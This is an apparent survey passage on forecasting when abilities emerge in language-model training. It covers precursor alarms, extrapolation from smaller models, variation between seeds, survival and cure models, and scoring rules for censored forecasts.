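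Howe then calculated the alarm time as a percentage of the onset time. Across 80 runs with various recipes, it ranged from 74% to 90%, with a median of 84%. The replacement rule therefore forecasts onset at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. Some of the runs were from the trap language, for which Howe used the combined alarm, so the pattern does not describe a single precursor. The percentages also depend on the threshold, because lowering the required previous-token score from 0.10 to 0.05 would trigger the alarm earlier.

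The third test supports the replacement rule, but its intervals are wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, the alternatives are:

| Basis of the forecast | Forecast onset (steps) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 |
| Multiple of the alarm time | 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 |
| Range of the 30 earlier seeds, with no alarm | 5,650 to 7,400 | 1,750 |

For a recipe that someone has already run many times, the replacement rule is little better than quoting the range of earlier onsets. It is more useful for a new recipe, because the upper end of its interval is only 1.23 times the lower end, while the 90% range from a recipe law like Kataria's spans a factor of about seven. The rule's interval contained the onset in all five tests, but that result is compatible with a true coverage as low as 48%, so this advantage needs a larger test.

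A forecaster could use the recipe law before training and switch to the multiple once the precursor appears. If the new recipe is worth repeating, calibration runs could then narrow the interval. But nobody can afford those runs for a very large model, and most abilities of interest have no known precursor.

### The precursor in public checkpoints

Howe also looked for the precursor in models that other groups had trained. In five series of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token score had reached about 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, roughly ten times its starting level, while the copy advantage was 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage had risen to 9.7 nats.

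The precursor appeared before the copying ability in two generations of OLMo models. In the first, the precursor was present at 8 billion tokens and the copying ability passed the threshold by 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the corresponding checkpoints were at 1 billion and 21 billion tokens. The precursor's actual lead in OLMo 2 could be anything from almost nothing to more than 20 billion tokens, because the copying ability may have appeared at any point between those checkpoints.

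The first OLMo result seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' view that induction heads had probably formed before that model's earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. The difference may arise partly because they mark the event by the first bend, which comes earlier than Howe's threshold of 2 nats. At 8 billion tokens the advantage was 0.71 nats, so copying had begun but was still weak.

In Pythia-70M, the ability later faded, and the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens (about step 32,000 of 143,000). A precursor alarm can therefore correctly predict the onset without indicating whether the finished model will have the ability.

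These checkpoints show which change came first, but they cannot be used to test forecasts for individual seeds. Howe's explanation, which holds for the series Howe examined, is that public collections have only one run per recipe. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten seeds per size for PolyPythias, but those runs cannot be used for this test either because they have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when copying appears.

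The same gap weakens another of Howe's conclusions. All five Pythia series jumped at the same checkpoint, which Howe takes as evidence that the recipe determines the timing. The jumps could still have been up to about 500 steps apart.

PolyPythias could still test forecasts for abilities that appear later, when the gaps between checkpoints are small compared with the differences between seeds. For example, a researcher could choose a precursor for indirect object identification, whose onset Baherwani and colleagues dated in these models. The researcher could then set an alarm rule using five of the seeds and use it to forecast onset in the other five.

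## Forecasting onset in larger models from smaller ones

A precursor alarm can go off only once a run is under way. A laboratory deciding whether to train a larger model needs a forecast before then, and can base it only on smaller, finished models. If those models already have some of the ability, the forecast can extend to much larger models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The paper attempts the harder task of predicting when an ability will appear while every available model still scores near chance.

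Flat scores from small models are not enough on their own to forecast when a capability will appear in a larger one. Suppose four small models have losses of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 on a four-option test, and all score 25%, which is chance. A steep S-shaped curve centred on a loss of 0.7 fits these scores, and so does an equally steep one centred on 0.5. For a model with a loss of 0.6, the first curve predicts a score of 96% and the second predicts 29%. A forecaster therefore needs a measurement that changes across the small models even while their scores stay at chance.

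### Fine-tuning the small models

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples of the task makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does. More examples move the onset further. Their method measures this shift and extrapolates back to a model without fine-tuning:

1. Take checkpoints from the pretraining of a small model and record the loss L of each. Models of different sizes with the same loss score about the same, so the loss can serve as the measure of scale.
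2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on several amounts of task data, D.
3. Describe the scores with a line that is flat and then bends upwards, A · max(E − L, 0) + B. Here B is the flat score, A is the slope and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise.
4. Let E depend on the amount of data, E = k · ln(D)^α + C, and fit all the constants together.
5. Set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt and calculate E.

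For example, if k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, the ability appears at a loss of 2.13 with 5,000 examples, 2.01 with 500 and 1.78 with five. The smallest useful datasets often had a few hundred examples, so the figure for five is a long extrapolation.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an openly published model family, and compared the forecasts with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true onset, the margin the researchers had set for success. When they removed the later checkpoints, the method still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, but only 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

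A margin of 0.1 nats can represent a large difference in model size. A separate forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test, placed the onset 0.15 nats beyond Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, at an estimated 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 in model size. The factor would be smaller for the OpenLLaMA models, because loss falls faster at smaller scales, but the margin could still be a large part of a two- to fourfold lead.

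The method gives a probability distribution as well as a central estimate. Snell and colleagues drew 100,000 plausible sets of constants and calculated an onset from each. For APPS, this gave a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion parameters. Nobody can check that forecast without a larger model trained on the same data. On the four main tests, the distributions generally peaked near the true onset, with a tail toward later onsets, but four tests are too few to check calibration. Even if all four 90% intervals had contained the true onset, the method's actual coverage could still be as low as 40%.

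The distribution also omits variation between seeds. All the checkpoints in the main fit came from a single 3-billion-parameter run, so they share any effect of that run's seed. Another seed might have shifted every point in the same direction without widening the interval.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning makes an ability form sooner or brings out one the model already has. Zhao and colleagues read the result as a sign that small models may have enough capacity but see too few relevant examples in pretraining. In either case, a forecast for prompted models does not apply to fine-tuned models, which may gain the ability at a smaller scale.

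### Measuring very small pass rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for progress too small for an ordinary test to detect. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They used r = 1 or 2 and usually stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

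They then assumed that the pass rate follows

p = exp(−c · N^−α)

where N is the number of parameters. This is the formula from the emergence debate, with a positive exponent α and a minus sign in front of it. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the model takes the square root of the pass rate. A model that passes 0.001% of the time would improve to 0.3%, 5.6%, 24% and 49% over four such steps. With one attempt at each of 164 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero.

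Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They fitted either one curve to the average pass rate or a separate curve to each question. For questions that small models never passed, they used the loss on the correct answer instead.

| Test | Measured pass rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
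|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The 0.05% error reported in the abstract is the smallest of the four and must be partly luck. With two correct answers for each of HumanEval's 164 questions, random sampling alone would leave an uncertainty of at least 5% in the average if the questions were equally hard. The estimate r/K is also biased. When r = 2 and the true pass rate is small, it averages nearly twice the true rate, whereas (r − 1)/(K − 1) has no such bias. The bias affects the predicted and measured scores alike, so the comparison is still fair, but neither score is reliable as an absolute pass rate.

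PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, because guessing gives a pass rate of 25% that hides small improvements. It would also predict onset too late when larger models improve faster than its formula allows, as they did on five of eight artificial tasks. On the other three, the smallest models never passed, and Hu and colleagues could not classify the curve.

They proved that a chain of reasoning steps cannot explain this acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits the whole chain, so growth slows. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the same task and the best one determines the result. A curve based on two circuits fitted the scores better, but they drew it after seeing all the results and did not use it to forecast.

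### Predicting the loss first

A third approach forecasts the loss on a task and then converts it into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size, to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

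The first step fits the loss on the correct answers as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where D is now the number of training tokens and E is the loss that remains however large the model. The second step fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints. All 16 models together cost less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. The forecasts were within two points on four tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, but the average error over eight tests was about four points. On ARC-Challenge the error was 17% of the true score.

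The noise between checkpoints helped predict these errors. Across ten tests, the movement in loss over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. A forecaster can measure that noise before training the large model.

However, Bhagia and colleagues did not forecast an onset. They scored MMLU in the full-text format because models can use the letter format only once they have several billion parameters. This made the small models informative, but it avoided the jump that a forecast of onset would need to predict. Loss can improve smoothly while accuracy stays flat. *LLMs on the Line*, a 2025 paper on how losses on different datasets relate, found that the loss on ARC-Challenge still followed a power law for models that never beat chance. Such a loss is easy to extrapolate, but the extrapolation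 does not show where accuracy will start to rise.

### Tests of downstream scaling in 2025

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss is unnecessary and that two fitted steps compound their errors. They predict accuracy Q directly from training compute C:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

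This formula has the same form as Hu and colleagues', but uses compute instead of parameters. For multiple-choice tests, the score is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was two points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

Bhagia and colleagues had also tried forecasting in one step from parameters and tokens, but their forecasts missed by more than 30 points on average. They used a different formula and extrapolated much further, so the two results do not directly conflict. The table compares the four methods. The lead is the target's compute divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit.

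| Method | Lead in compute | Ability in the fitted models | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Near chance without fine-tuning | Distribution |
| Hu and colleagues | About 2.6 times | Very small but measurable | Point |
| Bhagia and colleagues | About 80 and 200 times | Visible in the chosen format | Point |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times | At least 5 points above chance | Point |

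Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs below that level from the fit because their scores were too noisy. Their results strengthen the case for extrapolating a score that has begun to rise, but not for extrapolating one that hasn't. The longest leads in the table also come from a method that avoided the onset.

Even visible scores do not always follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy. A task counted as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so the 39% is not a general success rate for forecasting. An S-shaped curve like the one Bhagia and colleagues used might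 fit some of the tasks that jumped.

More worryingly, their comparison of two experimental set-ups found that CommonsenseQA scores changed direction with scale in one and rose cleanly in the other. The set-ups used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer options. In another comparison, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which training dataset seemed better for a question-answering task. A forecaster should therefore use the same data and test format for the small models and the target model, and check the fit on a held-out model before relying on it.

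### What three single runs can suggest

These studies mostly trained one model at each combination of size and data. This is risky for an ability that some runs acquire and others do not, as Zhao and colleagues' experiments with hundreds of seeds show. Some of the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues counted could come from chance differences between seeds, but nobody has repeated those runs to check.

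Suppose the success probability is 10% at a compute of 1 unit, 50% at 3.2 units and 90% at 10 units. Successful runs score 60%, 70% and 80% at the three scales, and failed runs always score 2%. A laboratory that trains one model at each scale could see any of these results:

| Scores at 1, 3.2 and 10 units | Probability | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 70%, 80% | 40.5% | The ability appears between 1 and 3.2 units |
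| 2%, 2%, 80% | 40.5% | The ability appears between 3.2 and 10 units |
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 4.5% | The ability improves smoothly |
| 2%, 2%, 2% | 4.5% | The ability needs more than 10 units |
| A success followed by a failure | 10% | Larger models can lose the ability |

In 81% of cases, the laboratory would see a clean threshold, but two laboratories could easily place it on different sides of 3.2 units. A standard fit would make the mistake worse, because if every failure comes at a smaller scale than every success, the best-fitting curve for the success probability is a vertical step. That implies certainty about a threshold that does not exist.

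### Fitting two curves

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to predict both the likelihood of success and the performance of a successful run. One way to do this is:

1. Choose the score that separates success from failure before looking at the results. Zhao and colleagues used 20% for addition and 50% for counting.
2. Train several seeds at each scale and count the successes.
3. Fit the success probability p to these counts, for instance with ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · log₁₀(C). The best values of a and b maximise the product of p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) over all scales, where k is the number of successes in n runs.
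4. Fit a separate curve to the scores of the successful runs, such as the one from Krajewski and colleagues.
5. Extrapolate both curves. The chance that a new run reaches a required score is p multiplied by the share of successful runs that would reach it.

In the example above, a is about −2.2 and b about 4.4. At 10 units, the success probability is 90% and successful runs score 80% on average. If their scores vary with a standard deviation of five points and the required score is 75%, about 84% of successful runs reach it. The forecast probability that a run reaches the required score is then 0.90 × 0.84, or about 76%.

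Measuring the first curve takes a lot of compute. Suppose a forecaster trains 20 seeds at 1 unit and 20 at 2 units, and two succeed at 1 unit and six at 2 units. The fitted success probability at 4 units is 62%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 95%. Ten times as many seeds with the same success rates would narrow the interval to 44% to 78%. The 40 runs use 15 times as much compute as the run at 4 units, and the 400 runs use 150 times as much. For a large language model, a forecaster will usually have to estimate the curve's steepness from smaller tasks and allow for a wide error.

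The shape of the curve is also an assumption, and a curve with a constant b cannot reproduce a dip in the success probability like the one in the counting task. Success and failure may not be separate groups at every size. In one version of the question-formation experiment, three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70% accuracy instead of settling on one rule. A 50% cut-off would still count most of them as successes, so a forecaster should plot all the runs before sorting them into two groups.

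### The case for continuity

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. If abilities could appear without warning at any scale, developers would have to prepare for all of them at once. The assumption does not extend to calendar time, because research effort could accelerate. It also allows some jumps, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general.

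The paper supports this partly with history, since large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve, and partly with evidence from broad benchmarks. One study predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of the target model's compute. Another extrapolated aggregate scores over a tenfold increase in compute and had errors of up to 20 points, so forecasts of broad scores can still be quite inaccurate.

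Single tasks are less predictable, but a search of the literature found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90%. Its two examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test of judging decisions without hindsight, and each involved roughly ten times more compute. With so few models over such a wide range of compute, a smooth improvement can look like a jump.

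The paper also cautions that, although Schaeffer and colleagues turned many jumps into gradual curves by changing the metric, researchers may recognise the right smooth metric only after seeing the ability appear on the metric people care about. A metric chosen this way explains a past jump without showing that anyone could have forecast it. New prompting techniques or tools could also raise the abilities of a model already in use, which studies with a fixed set-up would miss.

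Continuous metrics do not remove every jump either. Snell and colleagues still saw an abrupt onset on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they measured the probability of the correct answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with partly reset Qwen models, the low-scoring copies even formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. Training more models at closely spaced scales would not solve this problem. In the worked example, if a laboratory trains one model at 3.2 units of compute and a second with 20% more, there is a 29% chance that the first fails and the second succeeds.

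This weakens the case for continuity more for single abilities than for general capability. As with the benchmark curves in PolyPythias, an average over many independent abilities can rise smoothly even when runs differ in which abilities they have. But if many of the abilities depend on the same precursor, they could appear or fail to appear together, and the average would no longer be smooth.

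## Writing and scoring a forecast for a single run

A complete forecast for a single run has two parts. One is the probability p that the run acquires the ability within its budget, meaning the number of steps it will last. The other is the distribution of the onset time if it does. Together they give the chance that the run still lacks the ability at step t:

S(t) = 1 − p + p · S₁(t)

Here S₁(t) is the share of successful runs that have not yet acquired the ability at step t. It falls from 1 to 0 over the budget, so S(t) falls from 1 to 1 − p. If p is 70% and half of the successful runs have the ability by step 40,000, then S(40,000) is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65.

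The same formula updates the forecast during training. If the ability has not appeared by step t, the chance that it will still appear is p · S₁(t)/S(t). At step 40,000 in this example, that is 0.35/0.65, or 54%, down from 70% at the start.

Statisticians call this a cure model because they developed it for medical trials in which some patients never relapse. A run that never acquires the ability corresponds to a cured patient. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains when such a model is justified, and its conditions apply to training runs too.

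### A survival curve from ten seeds

Suppose a forecaster has trained ten runs of one recipe, each with a different seed, for 100,000 steps. Seven runs acquired the ability, at steps 22,000, 28,000, 31,000, 37,000, 44,000, 56,000 and 81,000. The other three had not acquired it when training ended, so their times are right-censored at 100,000 steps.

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival curve from such data. At each onset, it multiplies the current share by the fraction of the runs still under observation that did not acquire the ability at that step. If all three unsuccessful runs lasted the full 100,000 steps, the curve simply drops by ten points at each onset. The method becomes useful when a run ends early. The last two columns show what happens if a hardware failure had stopped one of the three at step 40,000:

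| Onset (steps) | Runs observed | Share still without the ability | Runs observed, one stopped early | Share still without the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 28,000 | 9 | 80% | 9 | 80% |
| 31,000 | 8 | 70% | 8 | 70% |
| 37,000 | 7 | 60% | 7 | 60% |
| 44,000 | 6 | 50% | 5 | 48% |
| 56,000 | 5 | 40% | 4 | 36% |
| 81,000 | 4 | 30% | 3 | 24% |

With the early stop, the estimated success probability is 76%. Counting the stopped run as a failure would give 70%, and leaving it out would give 78%.

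This calculation assumes that the stopped run was as likely to succeed as the others still training. That is reasonable if the hardware failed, but not if the training itself broke down. A forecast of whether a run will grok at all should count runs that broke down as failures. In the grokking sweep of *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, counting them this way lowers the success rate from 83% to 77%.

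The average of the seven onsets, 42,700 steps, is a poor forecast for a single run because 60% of the runs still lacked the ability at that step. The average also depends on how long the researcher waited. If the three unsuccessful runs had continued and two had acquired the ability at steps 110,000 and 130,000, the average over successful runs would have risen to 59,900 with no change to the recipe.

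The effect is large in real data. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained 25 ordinary one-layer networks for 50,000 steps, and eight grokked, with an average onset of 37,350 steps. Counting the other 17 as 50,000 raises the average to 45,952. They report both averages, but other studies report only the average over runs that succeeded. The average times in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* leave out every run that missed the threshold within its budget. In a control experiment by Truong and colleagues, two of 30 runs failed to grok within 50,000 steps, and the reported average delay appears to cover only the other 28.

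### The interval around seven out of ten

Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the success probability. The usual textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the estimate following a bell curve. With few runs it often doesn't. The table compares this with three alternatives:

| Method | 95% interval for 7 of 10 | 95% interval for 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve approximation | 42% to 98% | 100% to 100% |
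| Clopper-Pearson | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% |
| Wilson | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all values of p equally likely beforehand | 39% to 89% | 72% to 100% |

The top row implies that after ten successes the next run is certain to succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that even with 100 observations, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in its simulations. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Clopper-Pearson intervals are somewhat wider but almost always reach 95% coverage, while the Wilson interval's coverage dropped to 89% in the worst case.

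Differences between recipes are even harder to establish. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* treats a gap of less than about 30 percentage points between two ten-seed success rates as noise. On one of its tasks, none of three pilot runs succeeded at one amount of training data, but three of ten seeds succeeded at the same setting.

A forecast for a single run still needs only one number for p. Under the Bayesian method, it is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. The width of the interval affects how readily the forecaster should change that number when more runs finish.

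### When failed runs might only be slow

If p is the chance of success within a fixed budget, the share of earlier runs that succeeded within that budget estimates p for a new run with the same budget. For a longer run, the estimate also depends on whether the failed runs would have succeeded with more training.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show that answering this requires follow-up past the time when nearly every patient who will relapse has done so. With shorter follow-up, a patient who will relapse late looks the same as one who is cured. Among the 261 patients in one arm of a leukaemia trial, the last relapse, death or treatment failure came after 4.6 years. The survival curve then stayed flat at about 33% until follow-up ended at 7.3 years. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling. They also cite a re-analysis of six cancer trials, in which longer follow-up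 changed estimates of average survival meaningfully, but not in a predictable direction.

One of their tests compares the quiet stretch after the last event with an equally long window before it. The more events in that window, the less likely it is that the quiet stretch is a coincidence. The test requires at least ten events in the window, and the trial arm had 19. In the ten-seed example, the quiet stretch lasts from step 81,000 to step 100,000, and the window before it contains one onset. A study with ten runs and at least one failure could never pass, because it would have at most nine onsets.

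Hampton's eight successful runs succeeded late in the budget, on average at step 37,350 of 50,000, so many of the other 17 may have needed only a little more training. The 32% success rate is a fair basis for forecasting another 50,000-step run, but we can infer little from it about a run of 100,000 steps.

### The Weibull model of the grokking sweep

A forecaster with runs from many recipes can fit one model to all of them, including the censored ones. A common choice is the Weibull distribution:

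S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ is the time by which 63% of runs have had the event. The shape k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and rises if k is larger.

In an accelerated-failure-time model, the recipe changes only λ. If one recipe is twice as slow as another, its survival curve is the same curve stretched to twice the length. *Experimental Comparison of Semi-parametric, Parametric, and Machine Learning Models for Time-to-Event Analysis* (2020) gives the usual form:

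λ = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

If each x is the logarithm of a training setting, this model is a power law like the one Kataria fitted to the successful runs. Unlike Kataria's fit, it also uses the censored runs.

Kataria fitted this model to all 356 runs, 59 of them censored, and found a shape of k = 1.4 and a concordance of 0.71. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of runs that the model puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. *The C-index illusion* (2026) points out that concordance measures only the ranking. Doubling every predicted onset time would leave it at 0.71, so it gives no evidence that the predicted times or their spread are right.

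The shape of 1.4 is easy to misuse. A Weibull distribution with that shape has a coefficient of variation of 72%, whatever its scale, while the median spread between seeds in the same study was 8%. For a recipe with a median onset of 10,000 steps, the two figures give very different 90% ranges:

| Source of the spread | 90% range (steps) |
|---|---|
| Weibull fit across recipes, k = 1.4 | 1,560 to 28,400 |
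| Seeds of one recipe, 8% | 8,800 to 11,400 |

The Weibull range is wide because it covers all the variation that the formula for λ doesn't explain, and most of that variation comes from differences between recipes. Matching a seed spread of 8% would require a shape parameter of about 15. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, the pooled onset times form two clusters, one for each of two weight decay strengths, so the gap between them comes from the recipe rather than chance.

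Kataria takes the shape parameter, k = 1.4, to mean that the hazard rises mildly during training, because a network speeds up once it has begun to change. With this value, doubling the time raises the hazard by 32%. But mixing fast and slow recipes makes the hazard look flatter than it is in any one of them, because the fast runs gain the capability first and the remaining runs are mostly slow. Within one recipe, the hazard probably rises far more steeply.

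The model also implies that every run eventually groks, since a Weibull curve always falls to zero. This conflicts with Kataria's conjecture that weak weight decay can prevent grokking however long training lasts. A cure model could accommodate both runs that grok and runs that never do, with the latter as its "cured" group. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues fit models with and without a cured group and compare them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. On the leukaemia data, the Weibull model scored 589 with a cured group and 633 without. Running the same comparison on the 356 grokking runs would be an easy way to test the conjecture, though the fixed cut-off at step 150,000 would limit what it could show.

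### Combining the layers of uncertainty

The new run will rarely match the earlier ones in every respect. Besides the seed, a forecaster has to allow for errors in the fitted values, for changes in the recipe and for differences in the event criterion. A simulation can combine them:

1. Fix the budget and the event criterion for the new run. If the earlier studies dated onset by another rule, draw a random factor to convert their times.
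2. Draw a success probability from the Bayesian distribution that seven successes in ten runs imply.
3. Draw a typical onset time, since seven onsets only estimate it.
4. Draw the effect of the change in recipe on the typical onset and on the success probability.
5. Use the drawn probability to decide at random whether the run succeeds. If it does, multiply the typical onset by a random factor for the seed.
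6. If the onset falls after the end of the budget, record no onset.
7. Repeat all the steps 10,000 times. S(t) is the share of simulated runs still without the ability at step t.

A forecaster predicting several new runs of one recipe should repeat only steps 5 and 6 within each round. The runs share any error in the earlier steps, so they will tend to be early or late together.

Suppose a forecaster changes the learning rate of the ten-seed recipe and expects the change to affect the timing but not the success probability. The table gives the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the onset time for each layer. The seed value comes from the seven onsets, the value for the typical onset is the seed value divided by √7, and the other two are assumptions.

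| Layer | Standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.44 | 50% |
| Estimate of the typical onset | 0.17 | 7% |
| Change of recipe | 0.40 | 41% |
| Event criterion | 0.10 | 3% |
| Combined | 0.63 | |

When the layers of uncertainty are independent, their variances add. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 1.11 and make the forecast far too wide. With the correct total, the median onset for a run that learns the ability is about 39,000 steps, and the 90% range is 14,000 to 110,000. Seed variation alone would give a range of 19,000 to 81,000. Both ranges treat the seed spread as known, although seven onsets are compatible with a true spread of about 0.28 to 0.97. A fuller simulation would also draw the seed spread from a distribution.

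Double counting can also happen in less obvious ways. Kataria's power law typically missed held-out runs by a factor of 1.5. Each prediction was for a single run outside the fit, so that error already includes the seed's effect and the errors in the exponents. A forecaster who uses it for a new recipe should not add either of them again. Similarly, a spread between seeds measured from widely spaced checkpoints already includes the error in dating each onset.

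Slow runs can also be counted as failures twice. The success rate of seven in ten already counts a run that needs more than 100,000 steps as a failure. But a smooth curve fitted to the seven onsets puts 1.7% of successful runs beyond step 100,000, and step 6 of the simulation would count those as failures too. Dividing p by 0.983 before the simulation corrects this. The chance of onset within the budget is then about 63%, compared with 67% for the original recipe, because the added uncertainty puts more onsets past the end of the budget.

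The assumption that p stays the same is the most doubtful. Hampton and colleagues tested a design that keeps the network's internal vectors at a fixed length and makes small networks grok quickly. The design succeeded with all ten seeds on addition with 97 numbers and with none of ten on addition with 59. It also succeeded in all ten one-layer runs but in no run at the tested depths of ten or more layers. Perfect success on one recipe can therefore be a poor guide to a related one, so a forecaster should often draw a large change in p at step 4.

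The event criterion also affects p. In Kataria's sweep, 301 runs grokked with a threshold of 85% accuracy, but only 287 with a threshold of 99%. It also matters whether the ability has to last, even when noise causes no false crossings. In Hampton's two-layer experiments, all 25 runs of the fast design crossed 95% accuracy, but only 20 were above it at the end, compared with 23 of the 25 ordinary runs. The fast design was therefore better if runs only had to cross the threshold, but possibly worse if they had to be above it at the end.

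### Scoring the forecast

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Over many runs, forecasters can be compared using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for stating the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) covers two proper rules that suit onset times, the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A lower score is better under both rules.

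Each needs a version for runs that never reach the event. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive these by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the run. Let F(t) = 1 − S(t) be the forecast probability of onset by step t, f(t) its density and c the budget:

| Outcome | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Onset at step y | −ln f(y) | ∫₀^y F(s)² ds + ∫_y^c (1 − F(s))² ds |
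| No onset by step c | −ln S(c) | ∫₀^c F(s)² ds |

The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It penalizes overconfidence heavily, and the penalty is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome a probability of zero. In a two-part forecast with success probability p, a successful run scores −ln p for the success plus −ln f₁(y) for the timing, where f₁ is the density of the onset time y among successful runs. A failed run scores −ln(1 − p).

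The CRPS penalizes a forecast less when the onset falls just outside the expected range than when it falls far away. It adds up the forecast's squared error at every step of the budget. The total is measured in steps, so slow recipes get more weight in an average. Scoring the logarithm of the onset time avoids this.

Neither score depends on what the forecast implies about times after the budget runs out. Two forecasters who agree up to step 100,000 get the same score from a 100,000-step run, even if one expects the remaining runs to succeed by step 120,000 and the other expects them never to succeed.

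Other ways of scoring censored runs can reward bad forecasts. Jonkers and colleagues tested published scores that use the forecast itself to fill in what happened after a run was cut off. In a simulation with forecasts designed to exploit this, three of these scores ranked the true distribution last out of five. The versions by Jonkers and colleagues ranked it first in every simulation in the main comparison. When cut-off times vary, their guarantee requires the reason for stopping to be unrelated to the onset time, given what the forecaster knows about the run. Runs that break down would often violate this condition.

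### A sharp and a vague forecast on the same runs

Suppose three forecasters predict the outcomes of ten new runs, and each uses the same probabilities for every run:

| Forecast | Before 20,000 | 20,000 to 40,000 | 40,000 to 60,000 | 60,000 to 80,000 | 80,000 to 100,000 | No onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1% | 60% | 30% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Vague | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
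| Sharp timing, p = 70% | 1% | 44% | 22% | 2% | 1% | 30% |

Three runs do not acquire the ability, and the other seven acquire it at steps 24,000, 27,000, 33,000, 38,000, 46,000, 55,000 and 68,000. For simplicity, the log score below uses the probability of each interval, and the ranked score replaces the integral in the CRPS with a sum over the ends of the five intervals.

| Forecast | Log score, all ten runs | Ranked score, all ten runs | Log score, seven successes | Ranked score, seven successes |
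|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.69 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| Vague | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.83 |
| Sharp timing, p = 70% | 1.38 | 0.91 | 1.46 | 0.60 |

Over all ten runs, the sharp forecast does worst by both measures because it gave failure only a 5% probability. The forecast with the same timing and a realistic success probability has the best (lowest) scores. If the scorer drops the three failed runs, the sharp forecast does best.

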